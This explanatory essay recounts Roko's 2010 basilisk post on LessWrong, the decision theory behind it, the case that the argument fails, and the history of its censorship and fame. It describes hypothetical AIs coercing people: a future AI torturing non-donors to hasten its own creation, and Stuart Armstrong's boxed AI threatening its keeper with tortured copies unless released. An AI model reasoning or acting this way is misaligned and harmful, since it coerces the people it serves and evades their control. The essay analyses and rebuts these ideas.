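# Roko's basilisk and what it shows about thought experiments that go wrong

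## What did Roko argue in 2010?

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a user called Roko posted to the internet forum LessWrong in July 2010. Roko argued that a superintelligent AI built for humanity's good might punish people who had known it could exist but had done too little to help create it. People who foresaw the punishment would work harder to create the AI, which would give it a motive to be the kind of AI that punishes.

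Other users mostly rejected the argument, and the forum's founder deleted the post within hours, which did a lot to make it famous. The argument sounds bizarre to most people who encounter it without background, partly because it assumes so much. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), an outsider's guide, counts at least four premises that hardly anyone outside LessWrong shared or had heard of.

### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

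Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum on reasoning and AI. Anyone with a few points of "karma", which users award each other by voting, could publish there, so a post's publication didn't mean that anyone agreed with it. Yudkowsky also had a research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which relied largely on donations. SIAI was concerned that someone would eventually build an AI far more capable than any human, and that it might destroy humanity without malice, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. SIAI wanted the first such machine to be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's word for an AI that preserves human values.

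This leaves open which values the AI should have and who should specify them. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI would pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He has since said the proposal was obsolete the year it appeared. But people were still discussing it as a current plan in 2010, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which has a long record of criticising LessWrong.

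### Boxes, prisoners and copies

The rest of the background comes from decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. The usual introduction is Newcomb's problem. A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices almost perfectly, sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, or nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has already made its prediction, and you must decide whether to take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

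According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best expected effects, counting only what the act causes. That means taking both boxes, since nothing you do now can change what is inside them. If the million is there, you get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, $1,000 instead of nothing. Yet people who reason this way leave with $1,000, far less than the $1,000,000 that people who take one box get.

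Yudkowsky's alternative was timeless decision theory (TDT), under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or accurately predicts that procedure. Omega could only have predicted your choice by working through something like your own reasoning, so whatever that reasoning concludes now, it also concluded in Omega's prediction. Under TDT, it is therefore best to be someone whose reasoning leads to taking one box. Omega need not be very accurate. If it is right with probability *p*, people who take one box average *p* × $1,000,000, and people who take both average $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. People who take one box get more on average when *p* is above 0.5005.

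The same disagreement arises in the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players. Each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Now suppose your opponent is an exact copy of you. Under causal decision theory, you treat the copy's move as fixed. Defecting then pays more whatever the copy does ($15 against $10, or $1 against $0), so you defect. Your copy does the same, and you each get $1. Under TDT, you take into account that one procedure produces both moves, so your moves must match. You can then get either $10 each or $1 each, so you cooperate.

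In 2010 TDT was more of a research programme than a theory. Yudkowsky's paper on it runs to 120 pages and puts off the formal statement of the algorithm, as RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* points out. The underlying idea is older and has a wider following. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called it superrationality, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld has since applied it to civilisations in other parts of a multiverse. He argues that if we take their values into account, they are more likely to do the same for ours. This is acausal trade, cooperation between agents who cannot affect each other but can each predict what the other will do. The agents need not be alive at the same time.

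### Armstrong's blackmailers

If agents can bargain by predicting each other, it seems they can also make threats that way. Suppose you could read the program of an agent that will exist a century from now, and the program has it reward you if you left it a fortune and punish you if you didn't. Nobody has to deliver this threat, because you know about it from the program. If you are sure that somebody will run the program, you may feel you should leave the fortune. This is acausal blackmail. It fails if the later agent follows causal decision theory, because that agent will see no point in punishing anyone for a choice already made, and you can predict this. The argument therefore needs something like TDT.

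Another LessWrong contributor, Stuart Armstrong, had been posting about such threats for months. In February 2010 he published a short story in which an AI confined to a box threatens its keeper, Dave. The AI says that unless Dave releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will be in exactly his situation, and asks how certain he is that he is outside the box. Roko did not use the idea that the person being threatened might be a copy.

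Armstrong's post of March 2010 is the closer precedent. It set out a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at an SIAI workshop on decision theory. A baron has had an affair with a countess and wants hush money. Exposure would lower each one's utility (a measure of how good an outcome is for someone) by 100 units, and payment would move 10 units from the countess to the baron. If he is set on keeping quiet whatever she does, or on exposing the affair only if she pays, she keeps her money and both end on 0. If he is set on exposing it regardless, she again keeps her money and both end on −100. If he is set on exposing it only if she refuses, she must choose between losing 10 and losing 100, so she pays.

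The baron therefore does best to precommit to that last policy, which means binding himself in advance to an act he may have no reason to perform when the time comes. Because she pays, he never has to perform it. How much the act would hurt him no longer matters, and in Armstrong's telling he might as well threaten to burn down his own palace. This assumes that the baron can work out her response to each policy while she treats his policy as fixed, an advantage Yudkowsky called a superior epistemic vantage. Roko's version depends heavily on this large assumption.

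### The posts of 22 and 23 July

The basilisk argument is mostly the story of the baron and the countess, with a future AI in the baron's place and a charitable donor in the countess's. Roko arrived at it through a complaint about charity. He was then an intern at SIAI and a prolific, well-regarded poster. He had discussed some of the underlying problems with a roommate in Oxford who was working on them. The roommate later said the post rested on garbled versions of that work.

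On 22 July Roko published *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. The post argues that markets pay people for being useful to others, but charity has no such mechanism. In Roko's account, someone who gives a large share of their income to an effective cause takes something from a few people close to them, such as friends, a partner or children, to help billions of strangers by a tiny amount each. The people close to the donor notice and retaliate, while the strangers don't notice the help. Roko offered some evidence from studies of status and spending, and some from personal experience. He said his own family relations had suffered, and that the partner of somebody important in the movement to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) wanted that person to do less of this work for the sake of the relationship. The post is mainly about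 how other people penalize donors. It contains little about donors' guilt at neglecting their loved ones, which RationalWiki's summary presents as its subject.

The comments underneath show that not everyone on LessWrong revered SIAI. One commenter asked why it needed to exist. Einstein had done physics on the side while working as a patent clerk, the commenter said, and what would people have thought if he had instead set up a Relativity Foundation and spent ten years advertising a forthcoming theory? Others replied that hard problems need full-time work, which needs funding.

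The next day Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The original is gone from LessWrong, but RationalWiki kept a copy, and that is the version which *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article on the religious side of such thought experiments, lists among its references. IFLScience, a popular science site, quotes the central passage in the same words. With the jargon unpacked, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

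1. Suppose things go well, and humanity builds a single all-powerful AI that acts on CEV.
2. Every day without that AI is costly. More than 150,000 people die each day, many of whom it could have saved, so by its own values it should have come into existence as early as possible.
3. Money given to reducing existential risk makes its arrival likelier. If potential donors expect punishment for holding back, they will give more.
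4. So the AI may have precommitted to punish everyone who knew about existential risk and gave less than 100% of their disposable income. Roko thought that a CEV-guided AI might do this "if it were an acausal decision-maker".

The argument also relies on two background ideas. The first is that a simulation of you is you, a view Yudkowsky held. Many of the donors would be long dead, so the AI would have to rebuild them as simulations and punish those, which would frighten only people who shared that view. The second is a form of utilitarianism in which enough small benefits can outweigh one person's agony. Yudkowsky had argued that it would be right to torture one person for 50 years if that kept specks of dust out of enough people's eyes. By the same reasoning, a threat that made the AI arrive a day sooner could justify a good deal of suffering among donors. Roko granted that the punishment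 would be unjust, and called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

In Roko's post, the AI inflicts a living hell on a large part of those already working or giving to reduce existential risk, "say, the least generous half", while people who ignore the whole problem can look forward to a world of fun and plenty. Popular retellings instead have the AI punish anyone who failed to help. On this argument, thinking about the threat increases the danger, because the threat can only move someone who has modelled the AI well enough to foresee it. Roko himself argued that a donor who considers giving more to escape punishment gives the AI more reason to punish. He also mentioned that the scenario had already given one person at SIAI terrible nightmares.

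The trick in the post's title relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky regarded as plainly correct. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so if you buy a lottery ticket, a version of you wins in some branch. Roko argued that if you have firmly precommitted to donating all the winnings, you have kept your side of the acausal bargain. This would also lift the burden discussed the day before, since in nearly every branch the donor loses only the price of a ticket and has nothing to explain at home. The full scheme also involved acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches. Roko replied "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this.

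### What Roko wanted people to conclude

Part of Roko's motive was to point out a possible flaw in CEV, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. Many later accounts present the post as an appeal for donations, on the grounds that the AI will torture people who don't donate. The RationalWiki article also opens this way, with a comparison to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires little sacrifice. It reports the CEV motive much further down.

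The comments support the second reading. When another user objected that threats of torture were more likely to make an angry mob storm SIAI's gates than to bring in donations, Roko agreed and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He proposed that SIAI replace CEV as the goal for a Friendly AI with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". So Roko was using Yudkowsky's decision theory to attack Yudkowsky's own plan for a good AI.

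The confusion is partly about logic. Roko claimed that if humanity builds an AI that acts on CEV and reasons acausally, that AI will punish half-hearted donors. People can draw different conclusions from this conditional. Someone who is sure that humanity will build such an AI will infer that it will punish half-hearted donors, and may decide to donate. Someone who thinks this punishment plainly won't happen, because no AI that embodied humanity's considered wishes would torture its own supporters, can infer that humanity won't build an AI that fits Roko's description. Roko's own reasoning was similar to this second inference, but practical. He argued that the punishment would be terrible, so we should not build such an AI. Someone who says "If you drive home tonight you'll end up in a ditch" is likewise advising you to stay.

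Roko also seems to have thought that SIAI might really build such an AI. If he had only wanted to show that CEV was a bad design, he would not have needed to bring up a lottery ticket. Some months later, he put the probability of harm from such ideas at about 1 in 500.

### The name

The name "basilisk" came from a commenter on the post, jimrandomh, who compared the idea to the "basilisk" in David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. Langford had named the image after the legendary serpent that kills with a look. For some months people on the forum mostly spoke of "the Forbidden Post". Another user, cousin_it, first wrote "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. Writers now often use "basilisk" for the punishing AI, but jimrandomh used it for the idea, which supposedly harmed whoever looked at it.

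## Does the argument work?

The argument fails, but not for the reason most people think of first, which is that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone for the past. Some decision theories weaken that objection, so the case against the argument has to rest mostly on others. Roko ran several claims together, and they are easier to test separately:

1. The AI gains by existing sooner.
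2. Fear of punishment would make people help create it.
3. The AI would carry out the punishment, although by then the past is fixed.
4. People can predict the AI well enough for its real policy, and not just their idea of it, to change what they do.
5. No rival AI makes the opposite demand.

The argument needs all five. A donor who can reject any one of them has no reason to give more.

### When a copy has to count as you

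Some versions of the argument also require a simulated copy of you to count as you. Roko's central paragraph doesn't mention copies. The AI could directly punish any donor who lived to see it, so it would need copies only for those who died first. Popular retellings often make copies central anyway. In Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the AI threatens to make a perfect copy of your mind and torture it for "billions of subjective years" (quoted in West Coast Stat Views, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, 2026).

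RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* objects that if you don't identify with the copy of you, you won't feel its pain, so the AI has no incentive to hurt it. But most people would give up something to stop the torture of a stranger, so the threat would keep some of its force. The article's better objection is that an accurate copy of a dead person would require an enormous amount of information, most of which will no longer exist.

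In another version, you may already be the copy. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong post, asks whether you should help create observers who face this same question and will suffer if they answer no. If the world is as it appears, perhaps one person in 10,000 has ever considered the question, but if somebody has filled the universe with simulations of people considering it, nearly everyone has. So your considering it favours the simulated universe by about 10,000 to 1.

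That ratio determines how far to move from your starting probability, which the post doesn't establish. If you began by giving the simulated universe a one-in-a-million chance, you should end up at about 1%. The reasoning also supports any hypothesis on which most observers are thinking exactly your thoughts, as the post concedes.

### The AI's motive and the donors' response

The claim that the AI gains by existing sooner is the most plausible of the five. A humane AI could save many of the people who die each day, and almost any AI with a goal could do more towards it by starting earlier. But the AI's gain from a particular donor depends on how much sooner the donation makes it arrive, and one person's disposable income might bring that forward by minutes or not at all.

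It is much less clear that fear would make people help. Roko agreed at the time that threats were more likely to produce an angry mob than donations. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought nobody changes what they give because of acausal blackmail, and blamed laziness. The commenter had met two people who hoped a future AI would reward them for making its creation more likely, so an imagined AI can apparently motivate some people.

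Fear of a punishing AI also gives people a reason to build a different one. Yudkowsky said that if he had expected a particular design to torture people who hadn't helped, "then I would just build a different AI instead". One reply is that other people might build the punishing AI anyway, and you would then be safer if you had helped. But those people would have to choose a design that tortures non-supporters over all the designs that don't, and it is hard to see why they would.

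### Why punish the past?

By the time the AI can punish anyone, it already exists and the donors have made their choices. Under causal decision theory, punishing them wastes resources because it can't affect those choices. In a 2014 Reddit post, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the argument.

The AI might rewrite itself to follow a different theory, but this wouldn't help the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that causal decision theory tells an agent to change how it handles future dilemmas of this kind, but not those already under way. An AI that rewrote itself this way might become good at keeping its future threats, but it would still have no reason to punish people for what they did before it existed.

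The paper's own proposal is functional decision theory, a successor to TDT in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. A problem called Parfit's hitchhiker is used to show how this differs from causal decision theory. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers you a lift if you will pay her $1,000 in the city. If you follow causal decision theory, you won't pay, because you gain nothing by paying once you are in the city. The driver can tell, so she leaves you to die. Under functional decision theory you pay, because agents who would pay are the ones who get the lift.

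The punishing AI is like a hitchhiker who has reached the city. It already has the benefit, its own existence, and must decide whether to spend resources on the punishment that people expected. If it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay the driver, then punishment can't be irrational just because the past is fixed.

Most decision theorists don't accept this way of reasoning. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still describes causal and evidential decision theory as the two most influential schools. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen, and the hitchhiker still shouldn't pay after arriving. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He thinks their account is wrong. So the basilisk argument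 depends on a minority view, though not an absurd one.

Discussions of the argument often call the two agents in this kind of blackmail Alice and Bob. Alice is alive now, and Bob, who will exist later, uses a threat to try to make her leave him a large sum of money. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly, so if he follows causal decision theory, she can see that he won't carry out his threat and keep her money.

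If Bob follows TDT, he can reason that Alice is in effect running his program in her head when she predicts him. She will have predicted whatever he decides, much as a copy of you would make the same move as you in the prisoner's dilemma. Punishing her for refusing is then not obviously a waste, because if Bob were the kind of agent that didn't punish refusals, Alice would have known and kept the money.

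Even if Bob's reasoning is sound, an AI with humane values might refuse to act on it. Yudkowsky put the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped it exist at "~0". Roko argued that the lives saved by an earlier arrival could outweigh the donors' suffering. But a CEV-guided AI would accept this trade-off only if humanity would endorse it on reflection, and *Roko's basilisk* notes that such trade-offs often clash with people's moral intuitions. This is a strong objection to Roko's original version, but it doesn't apply to later versions on LessWrong, which replace the humane AI with one that just wants to exist.

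### What Alice knows and donors don't

Alice can be blackmailed only because she knows so much about Bob. Researchers study a similar situation in "program games", in which the players are programs that read each other's code before they move. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is byte-for-byte identical to its own. Another program, FairBot, reasons about what its opponent will do, so it can cooperate with programs that aren't copies of it. Programs like FairBot can provably cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without becoming exploitable.

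So Roko was right that agents can coordinate without affecting each other, at least if they can read each other's code. Even then, they may not cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that mutual defection remains an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Bargaining is harder because the players want different outcomes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) finds that they can still miss deals that would benefit both.

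Reading code is also difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Code analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Roko's donors had no code to read, since the AI didn't exist and nobody knew how to build it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even on purpose. He also asked why anyone would try, since success would only give the AI a reason to carry out its threat.

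A rough prediction may be enough for the argument to work, but it has to depend on what the AI would actually do. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher expected payout even if Omega is right only slightly more than half the time. But suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI will punish people, and would think the same about an AI that was only bluffing. The AI's real policy then doesn't affect the donor's decision, so the AI has no reason to follow through.

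### Punishing or bluffing

Yudkowsky also objected that an AI would much rather have people believe in the punishment than use resources to carry it out. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows when bluffing is better.

Suppose a person's compliance is worth *B* = 100 to the AI, and punishing someone who refuses costs it *k* = 1. People comply with probability *a* if the AI really punishes and *b* if it bluffs. An AI that really punishes can expect *aB* − (1 − *a*)*k* per person, and one that bluffs can expect *bB*. Punishing therefore beats bluffing by:

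(*a* − *b*)*B* − (1 − *a*)*k*

| How people respond | *a* | *b* | Advantage of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't tell a punisher from a bluffer | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| They can tell, and give in only to a punisher | 1 | 0 | +100 |
| They always refuse | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The first row most closely matches Roko's donors. Some of them may be frightened into giving, but the AI gets that money whether or not it punishes anyone, so it saves 0.7 by bluffing. If Alice gives in, she is in the second row.

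The formula also creates a problem for critics. If 30% of people comply with a real punisher, punishing is worthwhile as soon as fewer than 29.3% would comply with a bluffer. When the AI gains far more from compliance than it loses by punishing, people need to be only very slightly better than chance at telling a punisher from a bluffer for punishment to be worthwhile. Critics therefore have to argue that people's predictions would be almost completely insensitive to what the AI will really do, not just that they would be poor. That is plausible for a machine nobody has designed yet.

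A humane AI would also count the victim's suffering against punishing. If that raises *k* to 200 and 30% of people comply, punishing is worse than bluffing even if nobody complies with a bluffer. The drawbacks of punishing would stop mattering if everyone gave in, as they did for Armstrong's baron, but Roko expected the AI to punish about half of the people it threatened.

### Refusing on principle

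The AI has nothing to gain by threatening people who always refuse. Yudkowsky has said that under decision theories like his, rational agents should ignore blackmail. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless her victim pays her $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

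A victim who follows causal or evidential decision theory pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she starts the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory refuses, even after getting the letter, because agents who refuse don't usually get letters.

The victim doesn't refuse at any price, though. Suppose the blackmailer sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. If she does so 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still better than paying $1,000. The break-even error rate is 0.1%, and above that the victim should pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as an example of a rate at which she pays, apparently a misprint for 0.11%.)

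This is less reassuring when the threat is torture. If the harm is a billion times worse than the payment, the same calculation favours refusal only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a billion cases. Functional decision theory therefore supports refusing only when refusal reliably prevents the threat.

Vowing in advance never to give in doesn't protect an agent from every blackmailer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes "retro-blackmailers", who predict an agent's behaviour from its original source code. An agent following causal decision theory sees no point in rewriting itself to resist them, because the rewrite can't affect a prediction based on the old code.

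Another problem is that both sides can commit in advance. Always refusing blackmail is a good policy if the blackmailer will adapt to it, but the blackmailer has the same reason to always threaten if the victim will adapt. If both commit, the threat is carried out and both lose. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict for the most part, but thinks several common arguments for this are overconfident.

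In 2010, Yudkowsky advised accepting beneficial acausal trades and ignoring acausal blackmail. He acknowledged that he couldn't yet prove this was the right policy, and no accepted formal theory yet distinguishes the trades from the blackmail. One suggestion from LessWrong is that the other party is blackmailing you if it would do something worse for itself than its best alternative, purely to influence you. But an agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents may be able to change its best alternative.

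Nobody has proved in general that agents following TDT or its successors refuse blackmail, or that they give in to it. Yudkowsky and Soares show that an agent following their theory refuses in particular problems, given a description of what depends on the agent's decision. They admit they have no satisfactory account of how to work out those dependencies, which means asking what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output. They also claim their theory does best in "fair" problems, but have no formal definition of fairness. Rob Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), describes formalising precommitment as part of an important open question. Because of these gaps, some other form of acausal blackmail might work, but Roko's version would still require knowledge that his donors don't have.

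### Small chances and rival AIs

Another way to dismiss the argument is to count its assumptions. If it needs ten independent assumptions and each has an even chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The real assumptions aren't independent and nobody knows their probabilities, but people tend to overestimate the chance that every assumption in a long argument is true.

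A low probability of punishment may not be enough to defeat the argument. Suppose the probability is 1 in 1,024, the punishment would be as bad as losing a million units of whatever you care about, and avoiding it would mean giving up 100 units. The expected loss from the threat is about 977 units, so on a naive calculation you should comply. If the probability were a thousand times smaller, the AI could keep the expected loss the same by threatening something a thousand times worse.

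Yudkowsky had named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance of repayment seems worth the wallet, and Pascal hands it over.

One solution is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Another, from the economist Robin Hanson, is to assign a lower probability to claims that you are in a position to affect enormous numbers of people. Yudkowsky replied that this could mean rejecting such a claim even when the evidence for it was overwhelming. Without an agreed solution, the basilisk's low probability isn't enough to dismiss it.

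The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager is that a rival god could punish the conduct the first god rewards. Similarly, a rival AI could punish you for helping the basilisk, or punish people who give in to blackmail, so as to discourage blackmailers. If the opposite threats are equally likely and equally bad, they cancel out, however bad they are.

A commenter on *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a LessWrong thread, pointed out that future AIs won't be a random sample of possible minds. People will build them for particular purposes, and it is easier to see why an AI would want help with its creation than why it would want to punish that help. So the opposing threats probably won't cancel exactly. With large enough stakes, even a small imbalance matters. If one threat is more likely by one in a million and the harm is a billion units, the expected difference is 1,000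 units.

But rival AIs don't have to be exact opposites. Several possible AIs could each want help with their own creation, and money given to one project can't go to another. Before giving in, a donor would have to know which AI was most likely to exist and to punish, and which donations would satisfy it. Suspecting that the threats are unbalanced doesn't help unless the donor knows in which direction. To work that out, the donor would need to know almost as much about future AIs as Alice knows about Bob.

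## Why was the subject banned, and how did it become famous?

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew enough about a future AI for it to blackmail them. He deleted Roko's post anyway and banned the subject for more than five years. LessWrong users often posted far-fetched extrapolations of the forum's ideas, which others mostly downvoted and ignored, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. They might have treated Roko's post the same way if Yudkowsky had left it up.

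### The comment and the deletion

Yudkowsky replied within hours. He quoted Roko's remark about the person at SIAI who had had nightmares, then wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." The full comment, much of it in capitals, is on LessWrong's wiki page about the affair. Yudkowsky told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences deciding whether to blackmail him, because only that kind of thinking could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. He added that any acausal trade worth doing could wait for a Friendly AI, which would probably also cancel out the effects of any real blackmail.

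Eliezer Yudkowsky said he banned the post to avoid giving people horrible nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who had thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anybody foolish enough to try thinking about them this way knew the necessary detail, and wasn't sure he knew it himself. He explained that he had used capital letters because Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

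Within four hours, Yudkowsky had deleted the post and the whole discussion under it. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". That would be reason enough to remove it, he said, even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He said he would also remove any further comments on the subject.

Yudkowsky didn't say who these readers were. The post can't have harmed the person at SIAI, since the nightmares Roko reported had already happened. Yudkowsky may have meant the commenters who, according to RationalWiki, complained that just reading the post had made their punishment more likely.

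Roko left the forum and deleted everything he had written there. When he returned briefly a few months later, he said, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas." He also regretted following the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. His figure of 1 in 500 was a rough estimate of the probability that he had seriously harmed himself by thinking about these ideas. By 2020 he was saying that the many-gods objection defeats the argument.

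### Enforcing the ban

Users argued about the ban. One who had read the post agreed that it was dangerous, and another was willing to take Yudkowsky's word for it because he knew far more about AI. Someone who hadn't seen the post couldn't understand how anything on a forum could be that dangerous. Another user was furious and said people could use "it might increase the chance of an AI going wrong" to excuse almost anything.

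Some users didn't know that moderators were removing their comments. In December 2010, in the thread *Best career models for doing research?*, one user described wondering why nobody had answered their comment about Roko's post. The user had asked in the comment for a chance to edit it if it crossed a line, but then checked and found that other people couldn't see it. Someone replied that this was probably not a deliberate feature of the site.

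Another user tried to stop the deletions with a threat. *How to lose 100 karma in 6 hours*, posted on 10 December 2010, explains that its author had precommitted seven weeks earlier to raising existential risk by 0.0001% whenever somebody censored a post or comment on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had just removed another post, and the user announced that the risk had gone up 20 minutes after the removal. According to RationalWiki, the user's method was to email right-wing bloggers in the hope of provoking harmful regulation. The user was following the same strategy as Armstrong's baron, against someone who had publicly recommended ignoring blackmail. Yudkowsky didn't give in, and the user carried out the threat.

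Roko's former roommate in Oxford defended Yudkowsky's motives but thought the deletion was a mistake because it had led more people to read the argument. He also offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong wouldn't ban another topic in the next 20 months, leaving aside things like spam and threats.

The deletions had a worse effect on frightened people. The removed discussions contained many arguments against the basilisk, so anyone who came to LessWrong for reassurance found pages of "comment deleted".

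### How outsiders heard about it

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor mocked an idea "so horrible" that LessWrong had to censor it, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The passage eventually grew into a separate article. Because LessWrong banned discussion of the subject, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years.

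About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened a Reddit thread where people could discuss the basilisk without censorship. According to RationalWiki, he mostly told people there that their arguments were flawed without explaining why. He thought an explanation might itself be dangerous.

On 15 June 2014, a user of the link-sharing site MetaFilter posted *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), which repeats RationalWiki's sentences about distressed readers almost word for word. The post then jokingly warns newcomers that reading it may have condemned a simulation of them to eternal torture.

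A much larger audience heard about the basilisk on 17 July, when Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach correctly reported that Yudkowsky banned the subject because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the punishing AI to exist. But he also wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed all the premises, which made the basilisk "literally forbidden knowledge" for them. He quoted a friend's suggestion that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism".

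Auerbach's main evidence that LessWrong members believed the argument was the ban. According to the Alignment Forum page, neither Slate nor the outlets that repeated his claim had any other support for it. That page is LessWrong's own version of events, but Auerbach's claim does need more evidence, because one man's decision to delete a post is weak evidence of what thousands of other users believed. Auerbach was probably right that "some" members believed the argument, since that claims very little, but he also described LessWrong's users as "freaked out", which suggests a much more widespread reaction.

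Some months later, the webcomic xkcd ran a strip about an AI that wants to stay in its box. Its hover text mentioned the basilisk. LessWrong users discussed the strip in a thread called *Todays xkcd*, where several were exasperated with Yudkowsky for responding on Reddit with a long attack on RationalWiki, which the comic didn't mention. One user drafted a cheerful apology for him to use instead, and another thought MIRI should sell plush basilisks to raise money.

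Others in the thread complained that Yudkowsky had banned them from LessWrong's Facebook group after they discussed the Slate article there. He replied that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, not only people who mocked the basilisk. One of the banned users had spent months wondering what he had done wrong.

LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its wiki page on the basilisk. That year the musician Grimes included a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a music video. In 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun, found that she had already used it, and wrote to her, as The Conversation reported when they became a couple.

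### Yudkowsky's explanation in 2014

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He was shocked that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture people who knew about it, had promptly published it. Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right. It was obvious to him that an AI acting on CEV would never carry out such torture, so he had ignored that part of Roko's idea and thought about the whole class of similar scenarios.

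Eliezer Yudkowsky was afraid that "some unknown variant" of the idea might work. Nobody stood to gain from reading about any variant, so he saw no reason to leave the post up, however unlikely the danger was. He treated the idea as a possible information hazard, meaning information that can cause harm when people learn or spread it.

Much of this fits what he wrote in 2010. He was replying to a sentence about CEV punishing people, but he wrote about "distant" superintelligences and expected a Friendly AI to protect people from blackmailers. That makes sense if he had already dismissed the idea that the Friendly AI would be the blackmailer. In his deletion notice, he acknowledged that everything in the post might be false. He was clearly angry that Roko had published something Roko himself considered dangerous.

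But in 2010 Yudkowsky didn't say that Roko's version was wrong, and he didn't mention variants. He wrote that you have to be really clever to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and most readers would assume he meant the one Roko had just posted. He also wrote that Roko's own action might have given superintelligences more motive for blackmail. In 2014 he was describing his state of mind four years earlier, and after much public ridicule he had an obvious reason to distance himself from the argument.

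It is therefore credible that he never expected a Friendly AI to torture anyone. It is harder to believe that he worried only about unknown variants, because the 2010 comment suggests he thought the post as written might have made blackmail more likely.

Some LessWrong users complained that Yudkowsky's reasons for the ban kept changing, because he sometimes talked about protecting readers from distress and sometimes about superintelligences. This criticism is unfair, since he gave both reasons in his original comment. He also seems to have sincerely feared variants of the basilisk. Even in 2014 he was reluctant to explain why the argument failed, in case somebody worked out how to repair it.

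### How the story changed

The biggest change was to the argument's purpose. Roko had presented the threat as a reason not to build an AI that acts on CEV, but RationalWiki's editors took him to be promoting Yudkowsky's plans, and others followed them. Business Insider gave the moral as "You better help the robots make the world a better place". Rob Bensinger, who announced the end of the ban on LessWrong, pointed out that people who described the basilisk as an argument for donating never gave an example of anyone using it that way. He added that extorting money with a bad argument is much worse than owning a blog where someone once posted one.

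People also came to think that LessWrong as a whole believed the argument. As recently as 2026, West Coast Stat Views called it a "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website. In a sense it does come from there, but the site's users also posted comments rejecting it.

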